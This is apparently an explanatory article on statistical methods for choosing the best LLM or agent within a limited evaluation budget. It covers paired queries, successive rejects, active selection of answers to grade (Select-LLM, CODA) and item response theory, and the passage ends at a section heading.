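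Pairing improves the comparison between agents but not the estimate of how often the chosen agent succeeds. A's score after 60 runs still has a standard error of 0.059, and if the queries happen to be easy, all the scores will be too high.

Methods that give agents unequal numbers of runs lose some of the benefit of shared queries. UCB-E, with its constant set to 2, would give A about 248 runs and B about 102. If both agents work through the same list from the top, comparing their plain averages gives a standard error of about 0.044, while using only the 102 queries they share gives 0.038. A's extra runs make the comparison less precise because they are on queries that B never attempted.

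### Synchronized Successive Rejects

In *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Lyu, Nejma and colleagues (2026) added paired comparisons to successive rejects, an elimination method. In each phase of their version, Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), the remaining agents get the same queries and the same number of runs.

By the end of the original schedule for the running example, the two finalists would have attempted the same 107 queries. Agents are still ranked by their plain averages, which is already a paired comparison because all the remaining agents have attempted the same queries. Unlike with UCB-E, the evaluator has no constant to tune.

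Lyu and colleagues prove a guarantee that improves as the models become more similar in which questions they fail. The guarantee for ordinary successive rejects depends only on the gaps between the models' average scores, so it is the same whether two models fail on the same questions or on unrelated ones. With pairing, the difficulty of separating two models also depends on the variance of the difference between their scores.

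Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen (2023), in *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification*, work out that dependence for the fixed-confidence setting. For scores between 0 and 1, they show that the cost of ruling out option *i* is, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

min over better options *j* of [ Var(Xⱼ − Xᵢ)/(μⱼ − μᵢ)² + 1/(μⱼ − μᵢ) ].

Only A is better than B, so the difficulty of ruling out B is 0.1475/0.05² + 1/0.05 = 59 + 20 = 79. With separate queries it would be 175 + 20 = 195. The second term stays at 20 however similar the agents are. With pass/fail scores, this is because even if B never solved a query that A failed, the gap would mean that A alone solved 5% of queries, and the evaluator would wait 20 queries on average to see one.

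The minimum in the formula means that an option other than the best can be the one that rules out a weak option. Saad and colleagues give an example with three options. Two are nearly identical, except that one is slightly better, and the third is the best but unrelated to either. Comparing the two similar options eliminates the worse one with far fewer samples than comparing it with the best. For agents, the similar options might be two versions of one scaffold around the same model.

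To exploit this fully, the algorithm keeps testing an eliminated option, in case it helps eliminate others, for up to 82 times as many rounds as it took to eliminate it. A budget of a few hundred runs is far too small for that. A simpler variant stops testing options once they are eliminated, and its guarantee is based only on comparisons with the best option. If the options are independent, the number of tests needed is the same as usual, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

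Lyu and colleagues tested SySRs on language models rather than agents. Across 15 standard benchmarks, it had a lower average error rate than every method they compared it with. When they compared each method on its own worst benchmark, SySRs also needed the smallest budget to identify the best model reliably. According to *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, the method can reduce the cost of finding the best model by a factor of three.

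A later comparison was less favorable to SySRs. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) ran it as one of several baselines in a replay study, which simulates each method on a score matrix already recorded in full. The paper's own method, GittinsEval, treats the candidates as unrelated, so it does not use their similarity. At low budgets, GittinsEval generally matched or beat a group of methods that included SySRs on three benchmarks with 103 to 152 candidates. Its advantage was larger on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where the candidates were 1,500 combinations of model and prompt. The better of GittinsEval's two versions took its starting assumptions from the same data it was then tested on, which favors that version.

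The number of candidates may explain much of the MMLU result. With 1,500 candidates and a subject of 100 questions, the budget was 15,000 runs, a tenth of the full matrix. The original successive-rejects schedule then makes its first elimination after each candidate has answered two questions, when hundreds are likely to be tied for last. Giving every candidate the same questions can't help much when there are only two. An evaluator choosing among eight agents is in a much better position.

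### How much real models overlap

The saving from shared queries depends on how often the candidates fail on the same queries, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured this saving for 40 pairs of language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. For every pair, a paired test needed fewer questions than an unpaired one, by a median factor of 2.15 and a range of 1.33 to 5.39.

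The savings closely followed the textbook formula 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores, meaning their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. In the running example ρ is 0.66 and the saving is a factor of 2.97, so A and B are somewhat more alike than the typical pair. Keeping their success rates fixed and varying only the overlap gives the following:

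| Overlap between A and B | Discordant queries | Shared queries for 95% | Chance of right order with 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 44% | 474 | 81% |
| Kotawala's lowest saving | 33% | 356 | 85% |
| Kotawala's median saving | 21% | 220 | 91% |
| Running example | 15% | 160 | 94% |
| Kotawala's highest saving | 8% | 88 | 98% |

A much larger study points to a similar typical value. Wang (2025), a researcher at Meta, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The data include the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, so the finding covers agents that repair software as well as models answering single questions. For two candidates with similar success rates near *p*, a good rule of thumb on most benchmarks was

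Var(A − B) ≈ p(1 − p).

The difference between two agents' scores typically has twice the variance on separate queries as on shared ones, so sharing queries typically halves the number needed. By this rule, the variance for A and B on shared queries would be about 0.21 rather than 0.1475, and 140 shared queries would rank them correctly about 90% of the time.

Wang explains the rule by splitting the noise into two parts. Data noise comes from the choice of queries, some of which are harder than others. Prediction noise comes from the agent, which may succeed on one run and fail on the next. If an agent solves a query with probability *q*, the variance of its score on that query is *q*(1 − *q*). Wang finds that *q* roughly follows a U-shaped distribution across queries, meaning that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails most of them. Under that distribution, data noise and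 prediction noise each contribute *p*(1 − *p*)/2 to one agent's variance.

When two agents find the same queries hard, pairing cancels the data noise of both. It doesn't reduce the prediction noise, because the randomness in one agent's run is independent of the randomness in the other's. Each agent still contributes *p*(1 − *p*)/2, for a total of *p*(1 − *p*). Two identical agents that each succeed 70% of the time would therefore still get different results on about 21% of queries.

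Repeating each query and averaging the results reduces this remaining noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models solving about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points to pass the usual 5% significance test if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Both methods also helped in comparing two training runs that started from the same model and were scored on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They were indistinguishable in an unpaired analysis. With pairing, they differed by 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive saved versions of each model raised this to 3.5.

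### When pairing helps little

If success depends mostly on luck, testing agents on the same queries barely helps. For example, if A solves every query with probability 0.70 and B solves every query with probability 0.65, no query is harder than another, so there is no data noise to cancel. The two agents disagree on 44% of queries, the same rate as if they had been tested on separate ones. Real agents are rarely this erratic, but the more an agent's result on a query varies from run to run, the less sharing queries helps.

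Two perfectly consistent agents can produce the same 44% if their failures are unrelated, for example if one fails on long tasks and the other on tasks that need a web browser. Repeating the queries would not help, since each agent would get the same result every time. If each agent tends to succeed where the other fails, the covariance is negative and shared queries are worse than separate ones. At the extreme, A and B could disagree on 65% of queries. None of Kotawala's 40 pairs showed this pattern, but they were all language models answering the same kinds of exam question. Agents with different tools may have less in common.

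Pairing also helps less when the models are weak. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models with success rates of 24% to 29% on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Pairing cut the standard error of a difference from about 0.016 to 0.013, so the same precision would take about two-thirds as many questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly at the 5% level with or without pairing, and only three did after a correction for multiple comparisons. Models this weak probably get many of their correct answers by guessing, which would limit how much pairing helps.

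Even when pairing works well, it takes many queries to distinguish agents with similar scores. Kotawala calculates how many queries would give a 5% significance test an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed. By that standard, the benchmarks were too small for 11 of the 40 Open LLM Leaderboard pairs, and for four of the nine neighboring pairs in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, even though it has 12,032 questions. The four rose to six after accounting for correlated results on questions about the same subject. An agent benchmark that takes many queries from the same few software projects may have a similar problem.

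For A and B, the same standard requires about 463 shared queries, nearly three times as many as it takes to pick the better agent 95% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs far fewer runs to choose an agent than to prove the difference to someone else.

Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut for planning paired tests, multiplying an ordinary calculator's sample size by 1 − ρ. Several widely used calculators assume two separate groups and report the number for each group. With those calculators, the shortcut gives about half the right answer. For success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, it gives 515 queries instead of the correct 1,028. Calculating the sample size from the discordant share avoids the mistake because *d* − Δ² already includes the noise from both agents.

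At that rate, A and B would disagree on about 21 of 140 shared queries, with A winning roughly 14 and B seven. They would get the same result on the other 119, so 238 of the 280 runs would still be wasted because they would leave the difference between A and B unchanged.

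## Choosing which answers to grade by where the leading agents disagree

If answers are cheap to produce but expensive to grade, an evaluator can avoid most of this waste by collecting all the answers first and grading them only on queries where they differ. This is possible more often with language models than with agents, because running an agent usually costs more than grading its answer.

Grading a query here means finding its correct answer. The evaluator can then score every candidate's stored answer against it with almost no extra work, which fills a whole column of the score matrix. Dropping weak agents therefore doesn't reduce the number of queries to grade, and only the choice of queries matters. If an expert has to judge each answer separately, a query needs one judgment for each different answer.

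### The most that disagreement can save

In the running example, ordering A and B correctly 95% of the time takes about 160 shared queries. A and B are discordant on 15% of queries, or about 24 of the 160. An evaluator who knew in advance which 24 these were could grade only those and get the same result, reducing the number of gradings by a factor of 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

In practice, the evaluator can see where the agents' answers differ, but not where the agents are discordant (one right and one wrong), because two different answers can both be wrong. A and B are both wrong on the same 25% of queries. The more often they make the same mistake on these queries, the fewer of them the evaluator grades without learning anything about which agent is better.

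Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this for language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time among 71 models on HELM, Stanford University's collection of benchmark results. Among 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the figure was 42%. Applied to A and B, these rates give the following savings:

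| How often two wrong answers match | Queries with different answers | Gradings needed | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 15% | 24 | 6.7 |
| 60%, as on HELM | 25% | 40 | 4.0 |
| 42%, as on the Open LLM Leaderboard | 29% | 47 | 3.4 |
| Never | 40% | 64 | 2.5 |

Two wrong answers always match if a question has only two possible answers, and almost never match if the answers are long text. The bottom row still assumes that the evaluator can recognize two correct answers as equivalent. If every answer looks different, there is no saving.

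### Comparing two models at a time

The idea is older than large language models. In 2012, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, asked which items to label in order to tell a baseline model from a challenger. They derived the sampling probabilities that give a statistical test the best chance of detecting a true difference. The probability of choosing query *x* should be proportional to

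p(x) × √( average of (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ − Δ)² ).

Here p(*x*) is how often the query occurs in practice, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two models' losses on it (1 for an error and 0 otherwise), and Δ is the true difference between their average losses. The evaluator doesn't know the correct answer, so the formula averages over the possible answers. If there are two possible answers and the evaluator considers them equally likely, the formula reduces to choosing at random among the queries on which the models differ. The number of labels then falls in proportion to the share of such queries, as in the top row of the table.

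Sawade and colleagues tested the method on spam filters, image recognizers and two prediction problems with numerical answers, repeating each evaluation 5,000 times. When comparing two models, the method needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling. Simpler rules based only on the difference between the models' predictions did almost as well as the full formula.

For more than two models, they averaged the sampling probabilities over all pairs. This still saved about 70% of the labels with 13 image recognizers, but averaging gives every pair the same weight. With eight agents, comparing G and H would count as much as comparing A and B.

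*Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to written answers, again for two candidates at a time. Its method, DiffUse, represents the difference in meaning between two outputs as a list of numbers and uses it to choose which outputs people should compare. In experiments with hundreds of model pairs, DiffUse reduced the number of annotations by up to 75%.

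### Keeping a belief about which model is best

The evaluator needs a running estimate of which candidates could still be the best in order to concentrate on the leaders. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) introduced Model Selector, a simple way to keep this estimate for classifiers, which sort items into fixed categories. Model Selector gives each classifier a probability of being the best. After each label, it multiplies that probability by 1 − ε if the classifier was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With ε = 0.4, if one classifier is right and another is wrong, the first one's odds against the second increase by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

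Model Selector measures the remaining uncertainty about which candidate is best by the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain to be the best and highest when all are equally likely. For each unlabeled item, Model Selector calculates the new probabilities for every category the item could belong to and averages their entropies. It then selects the item with the lowest average for labeling. The expected fall in entropy is called the expected information gain.

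*All models are wrong, some are useful* tests its method on 16 datasets and more than 1,500 pretrained models, and reports that it needs up to 94.15% fewer labels than the strongest competing method. But going through every possible answer works only if there are few of them, and a news article has too many possible summaries.

### How Select-LLM chooses a query

Select-LLM, the method in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extends this approach to free text. It needs the models' answers and a measure *s* of how similar two answers are, usually from 0 to 1. For questions with short answers, *s* can be 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. For summaries and translations, it can be the share of words or phrases the two answers have in common.

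Write *a*ⱼ for model *j*'s answer to a query and *r* for the unknown correct answer. Select-LLM assumes that if model *j* is the best, correct answers similar to *a*ⱼ are more likely:

P(r | j) = exp( s(r, aⱼ) / τ ) / Z(τ).

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how much a good match counts. Under this formula, the model with the highest likelihood over a whole set of queries also has the highest average score.

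If *p*ⱼ is the current belief that model *j* is the best, the expected information gain from grading the query is

Σⱼ pⱼ Σᵣ P(r | j) × log[ P(r | j) / P(r) ],

where P(*r*) is the average of P(*r* | *j*) over the models, weighted by belief. If all the models give the same answer, P(*r* | *j*) equals P(*r*) for each of them, every logarithm is zero, and the query has no value.

The sum over *r* covers every possible correct answer, so it is impossible to compute for free text. Select-LLM gets rid of it in three approximations:

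1. It replaces *x* log *x*, where *x* is the ratio P(*r* | *j*)/P(*r*), with the quadratic (*x* − 1) + (*x* − 1)²/2. The linear parts cancel, and the squares can be rearranged into squared differences between pairs of models, each weighted by *p*ⱼ*p*ₖ. This is accurate when the models' probabilities are close to the average.
2. It treats the exponential as a straight line. The difference between two models' probabilities then becomes proportional to the difference between their similarities to the correct answer, s(*r*, *a*ⱼ) − s(*r*, *a*ₖ).
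3. It replaces the average of these squared differences over all possible correct answers with a multiple of 1 − s(*a*ⱼ, *a*ₖ), the dissimilarity of the two models' answers. The unknown correct answer drops out.

The third step makes the largest assumption. It treats answers as points in a space and assumes the correct answer is equally likely to lie in any direction, to the same extent for every query. A disagreement between two wrong answers therefore counts as much as one between a right answer and a wrong one.

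After dropping constants, Select-LLM grades the query with the smallest value of

Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ pₖ s(aⱼ, aₖ).

With exact matching, this is the probability that two models, drawn independently according to the current belief, give the same answer.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* tested the approximations on artificial answers, each a string of eight zeros and ones, for which the exact information gain can be computed. The exact and approximate rankings of queries had a correlation of at least 0.995. With 5 to 20 models, the simplified rule found the best of 100 queries 84% to 92% of the time and nearly always found one of the top five. But the artificial answers were random, with no systematic mistakes, so the test is weak evidence of how well the third approximation works on real text.

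### One step, worked through

Suppose that after some gradings the beliefs in A, B and C are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and that D to H no longer matter. With exact matching, the score of a query depends only on which agents give the same answer:

| Answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)² | 1.00 |
| Only C differs | (0.5 + 0.4)² + 0.1² | 0.82 |
| Only B differs | (0.5 + 0.1)² + 0.4² | 0.52 |
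| Only A differs | (0.4 + 0.1)² + 0.5² | 0.50 |
| All different | 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² | 0.42 |

Between a query on which only C differs and one on which only B differs, Select-LLM grades the second, because 0.52 is lower than 0.82. The first query can't separate A from B, the comparison most in doubt, but a plain count of disagreements rates the two queries equally because in both cases two agents agree and one does not.

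After the grading, Select-LLM multiplies each belief by exp(s(*r*, *a*ⱼ)/τ) and rescales. Suppose the correct answer turns out to match A and C. The new beliefs depend heavily on the temperature:

| | Before | τ = 3 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

At τ = 0.1, a single mistake reduces the belief in B almost to zero. If B had been right instead, the belief in it at τ = 1 would have risen to 0.64. If none of the three had been right, grading would have used part of the budget without changing the beliefs.

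Select-LLM sets the temperature before any grading. It scores each answer by its average similarity to all the models' answers, then runs the whole selection procedure with these scores in place of real grades. It does this for 14 temperatures from 0.1 to 5 and keeps the one that works best. The chosen values ranged from 0.1 to 4 across datasets, and small differences in temperature usually had little effect. Because Select-LLM tunes the temperature to find the winner quickly, the beliefs are best read as weights for choosing queries, not as calibrated probabilities that each model is the best.

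When the budget runs out, Select-LLM picks the model with the highest belief. If all beliefs started equal, this is the model with the highest average score on the graded queries. These averages can be biased because the graded queries are not a random sample.

### What Select-LLM saved

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* tested the method in a replay study of 156 language models on 23 datasets, with 8 to 31 models per dataset. The tasks included mathematics, question answering, summarization, translation and image captioning, but no multi-step agent tasks. For each dataset, the study drew 200 to 1,000 queries at random, let each method choose queries from the draw one at a time, and repeated this 1,000 times. The study defined the best model as the one with the highest average over all the queries in the draw.

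Select-LLM needed fewer gradings than the strongest competing method on all 23 datasets. The reduction ranged from 14.9% on Russian-to-English translation to 81.8% on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The largest reduction is a factor of 5.5, which is not comparable with the factor of 6.7 calculated earlier for A and B. The 6.7 is the gain over random queries, whereas the strongest competitor usually chose queries by disagreement too.

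On 17 of the datasets, that competitor was Min Agreement, which grades the queries where even the best-supported answer has little support. It keeps no estimate of which model is best. On six datasets, Min Agreement identified the best model more often than Select-LLM early on, for at most the first 16% of the budget. The full budget covered every query drawn, so with 500 queries this lead could last for up to 80 gradings, which may be all that an evaluator can do. Select-LLM initially assigns every model the same probability of being best and also selects queries with low agreement, so its early choice of model depends on whether the best model happens to do well on those queries.

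A wrong choice made early can also be much worse than the best model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Select-LLM found the best model in 70% of draws at one budget. In the worst 5% of draws at that budget, its choice scored at least 14.4% below the best model, compared with 2.4% for random queries. At a slightly larger budget, where Select-LLM found the best model in 80% of draws, the figures were 2.2% and 2.4%. Across all datasets and budgets, Select-LLM had the smallest shortfall in the worst 5% of draws in 64 of 92 comparisons.

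The results were similar when the goal was to find a model close to the best. For models within 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the top score, Select-LLM needed fewer gradings in 68 of 69 cases. *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models*, by Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, describes an earlier version that used a judge to help with annotation and reduced its cost by up to 58.33%.

Select-LLM needs the whole pool of queries before it can choose one. If queries arrive one at a time, for example from users, the evaluator has to decide immediately whether each is worth grading. *Contextual Active Model Selection* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) does this for classifiers by requesting a label with a probability that rises with the models' disagreement, weighted by current belief. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) studies the same problem for language models. One of its comparison methods considers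 only queries on which disagreement exceeds a small threshold.

### CODA: starting from the consensus

Select-LLM starts by treating all the models as equally good, although their answers already contain some evidence about which are better. If nine models out of ten call an image a fox, it probably shows a fox, and the tenth model is probably wrong. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses this evidence in CODA, a method for choosing among classifiers.

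CODA first adds up the models' predicted probabilities for each item and uses the category with the highest total as a provisional label. It compares each model's predictions with these labels to build a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each category for each correct category. Dawid and Skene developed this approach in 1979 to combine doctors' judgments of patients. CODA then blends the matrix with a cautious default and treats every entry as uncertain.

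From these matrices, CODA calculates a range of plausible accuracies for each model. The probability that model *k* is the best is then

∫ fₖ(x) × Π Fₗ(x) dx, with the product over all the other models *l*.

Here fₖ(*x*) is the probability density of model *k*'s accuracy at *x*, and Fₗ(*x*) is the probability that model *l*'s accuracy is *x* or lower. Integrating over all values of *x* gives the probability that model *k* is the most accurate.

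To choose an item, CODA considers each label the item could have, updates every model's matrix as if that label were correct, and recalculates each model's probability of being the best. It then requests a label for the item with the highest expected information gain and uses the real label to adjust the matrices slightly. Because the matrices are organized by category, a label on one picture of a fox also changes CODA's estimates of how the models will perform on other pictures of foxes. Model Selector and Select-LLM do not make this kind of update.

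Kay and colleagues compared CODA with five other methods on 26 image and text classification tasks, using more than 3,500 models. For each method, they added up the regret (how far the currently chosen model falls short of the best one) over the first 100 labels. CODA had the lowest total on 18 tasks. On more than half of the tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best.

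Much of the benefit came from the consensus, since removing it from CODA's starting beliefs significantly raised regret in the early stages. The rule for choosing items mattered less consistently. When CODA's beliefs were used to pick the model, labelling the items with the most disagreement sometimes did better than maximizing information gain.

CODA also failed badly on two tasks, CoLA and CivilComments. On CoLA, where models classify sentences as grammatical or not, CODA's choice was 0.4 percentage points below the best model after 50 labels but 56 points below after 100. CODA had switched to a model that gave the same answer for every sentence, because it overestimated how evenly balanced the two categories were. On CivilComments, where models detect toxic comments, CODA's total regret was 2.3 times that of random sampling, again because one category was much more common than the other.

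CODA needs a fixed list of categories, so it could help choose an agent that routes customer requests to departments, but not one that writes software.

### When the leaders share an error

Skipping a query on which A and B make the same mistake doesn't harm the comparison between them, but it can harm C. Suppose C is the best of the three but had bad luck in the early gradings, leaving it with a belief of 0.1. Grading a query that C gets right and on which A and B make the same mistake would let C gain on both leaders at once. But these queries score 0.82, so Select-LLM puts them off.

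Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agree on wrong answers more often than weak ones do, even when they come from different companies and have different designs.

Methods that start from a consensus have another problem, because the best model looks wrong whenever it is right and the majority is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%.

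Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, note that methods in the Dawid–Skene tradition typically assume that models err independently once the correct label is fixed. In their tests of 15 openly available models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. CODA is less exposed to shared errors than methods that rely on agreement alone, because it keeps collecting true labels. An evaluator who suspects a shared error would still do well to grade some randomly chosen queries, including ones on which the leaders agree. The evaluator can also use those grades to judge whether the leaders are any good, which can't be determined from their disagreements.

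### Different words, same answer

With free text, the evaluator also has to decide which answers count as different. Exact matching treats "1,200 dollars" and "$1200" as different answers, although they mean the same thing. A measure based on shared words can make the same mistake, and it can also miss real disagreements, because adding "not" to a summary reverses its meaning but barely changes its similarity score.

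With the beliefs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, this can make Select-LLM grade the wrong query first. Suppose all three agents give the same correct answer to one query in different words, and each pair of answers has a similarity of 0.4. That query scores about 0.65. On another query, A and C give identical summaries, and B's differs only by a "not" that lowers the similarity to 0.95, so the query scores about 0.98. Select-LLM would grade the paraphrases first because their score is lower, although only the other query can separate A from B.

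The choice of measure changed the savings in the replay study as well. On XSum, Select-LLM saved 85% of the gradings needed to get within 0.1% of the best model when it used word overlap to measure both similarity and quality, but 50% when it used a measure closer to meaning for both. On another set of news summaries, it saved 69% with word overlap and 79% with the other measure.

One method in Zouhar, Cui and Sachan's *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) selects texts for human evaluation when the systems' scores on an automatic metric vary widely. The spread in scores reflects differences in estimated quality rather than wording, so two good paraphrases need not count as a disagreement. The method works well only if the metric estimates quality accurately.

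Very hard queries cause a related problem. In the worked example, all three answers differ on the query with the lowest score. If only one answer can be correct, at least two of the agents are wrong, and quite possibly all three. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 leading models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the models wrote their own answers, there were questions that every model got wrong, but with multiple-choice options there were almost none. Models can therefore disagree widely on an open-ended question that doesn't show which of them is better. The evaluator can remove some of these queries by hand, especially those that turn out to be faulty.

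### Comparing what agents did

Similarity is even harder to define for long agent runs. Two coding agents may edit different files and run different commands, yet both fix the bug. Two others may write nearly identical code, but one fails because of a single wrong character. Comparing full transcripts would show more disagreement in the first pair, although only the second pair differs in outcome. Neither Select-LLM nor CODA has results on long agent transcripts.

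It makes more sense to compare outcomes, such as the number an agent reports, the final state of a database, or the behavior of a repaired program on sample inputs. This works well if the outcome is short and has a standard form. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) notes that exact matching and simple checks of the final state are often not enough for agents' complex outputs, and that they cannot assess reasoning or planning.

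Differences in formatting can also make agents seem to disagree when they gave the same answer. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a case study of an agent system for data analysis, found that evaluators need to separate real differences between agents from artifacts of the grading process. Its remedies include prompting agents to produce clean outputs, using keywords to locate the answer, and having a language model ignore differences in format. Taking these steps before selecting answers to grade would keep an evaluator from paying an expert to grade two versions of the same answer.

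All these methods reduce the number of answers to grade but not the number of runs. In the running example, having every agent attempt 160 queries would take 1,280 runs, far more than the budget of 480. If the runs are the main expense, the evaluator has to predict which queries A and B will answer differently before either agent attempts them.

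## Predicting which queries will separate the leaders before running them

We can predict where A and B will disagree from earlier agents' results on the same queries, from a statistical model of agent ability and query difficulty, or from patterns in the runs already made.

### Queries that about half of earlier agents solved

The simplest prediction uses pass rates. If 95% of earlier agents solved a query, A and B will probably both solve it. If a share *p* of earlier agents solved it, two agents drawn at random from the same population get different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 42% when it is 0.3 or 0.7, and less than 10% when it is 0.95.

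Ndzomga uses this to set a rule that new agents run only on queries that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) stays above half its maximum from about 15% to 85%, but Ndzomga chose the narrower band for convenience, to cut benchmarks by roughly half.

The March 2026 study tested agents rather than models answering single questions. It used records of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. The largest record is from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 101 agents attempted 89 command-line tasks five times each. The other seven benchmarks are from HAL and have 13 to 38 agents each, mostly with one attempt per task.

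Ndzomga hid one agent at a time, chose queries from the other agents' results, and checked how well rankings on those queries matched rankings on the full benchmark. In stricter tests, Ndzomga hid a random fifth of the agents, all agents with a particular scaffold, or all agents after a certain date. Competing rules used the same number of queries as the filter. The table shows the average rank correlation over these tests and the worst result from any random draw.

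| Benchmark | Agents | Queries kept | Mid-range filter | Random, average | Random, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 101 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 32 | 82 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SWE-bench Verified, small version | 28 | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| USACO | 13 | 93 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 26 | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
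| CoreBench Hard | 38 | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Online Mind2Web | 22 | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| SciCode | 24 | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

On the seven benchmarks other than SciCode, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the queries. Its average correlation on those benchmarks was 0.94, compared with 0.88 for random queries. On Terminal-Bench, which has the most agents and the least noisy scores, the two correlations were equal. The filter's clearest advantage is that it avoids bad draws. An evaluator draws random queries only once, and an unlucky draw on Online Mind2Web gave a correlation of 0.54.

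The rule selects too few tasks on SciCode, which is so hard that only four fall in the band. Ndzomga leaves SciCode out of the main results and advises widening the band to 25–75%, then to 15–85%, if fewer than a tenth of the queries qualify.

Much of the benefit comes from dropping the hardest queries. Keeping only the hardest queries gave an average correlation of 0.64 across all eight benchmarks, while keeping only the easiest gave 0.89, close to the filter's 0.91. The easiest queries did well mainly because, on a hard benchmark, they are often the mid-range ones. A greedy method, which repeatedly added the query that most improved its predictions for past agents, reached only 0.84 because it overfitted to those agents.

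On a single benchmark, the rankings could stay accurate even when the predicted scores were badly wrong. When Ndzomga tested unfamiliar scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, the predicted scores were worse than guessing the average score for every agent, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

These correlations are somewhat inflated, since the selected queries also count towards the full ranking that they predict. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring accuracy on queries withheld from the selection method. The inflation seems small for language models. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) found almost no loss when they chose questions from one half of a benchmark and predicted comparisons on the other half.

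### Item response theory

A pass rate of 50% can mean that the better half of agents solve a query and the worse half fail it. It can also mean that success has little to do with ability, for example because the grader has the wrong answer. Item response theory, which exam designers developed to analyze test questions, separates these cases. In its two-parameter version, the probability that an agent solves a query is

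P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the agent's ability and *b* is the query's difficulty, measured on the same scale. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination *a* controls how sharply that chance rises with ability, so a query with a faulty grader should have *a* near zero.

The evaluator fits the formula to the score matrix of earlier agents, which gives *a* and *b* for each query. For a new agent those values stay fixed, and its results determine θ. Fisher information measures how much one result is expected to narrow down that estimate:

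I = a² P(1 − P).

The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A query with discrimination *a* gives the most information, *a*²/4, when its difficulty equals the agent's ability. For an agent of ability 1 and queries with *a* = 1.5, a query of difficulty 1 gives 0.56 and one of difficulty −1 gives 0.10, so one well-matched query gives as much information as five or six of the easy ones. Tripling *a* makes a well-matched query nine times as informative.

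In an adaptive test, the evaluator re-estimates the agent's ability after each result, then runs the unused query that is most informative at that estimate. A success usually leads to a harder query and a failure to an easier one. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted the formula to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then used it to follow six other models through 61 to 94 stages of training each.

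To test validity, they measured how many places a model's predicted rank on one benchmark differed from its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With 50 questions, the average difference was 15.2 for random questions scored by plain averages, 11.1 for random questions scored by ability, and 8.8 for the adaptive test. With 500 questions, the figures were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3. Adaptive selection therefore helped more with 50 questions than with 500, where nearly all the remaining gain came from scoring by ability.

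With 50 questions, adaptive selection also produced results that fluctuated about a third as much from one stage of training to the next as those from random selection. It selected fewer mislabeled questions too, with an average of 0.01 in the adaptive test compared with 0.75 in a random set of 100 questions from MMLU.

### Aiming between two agents

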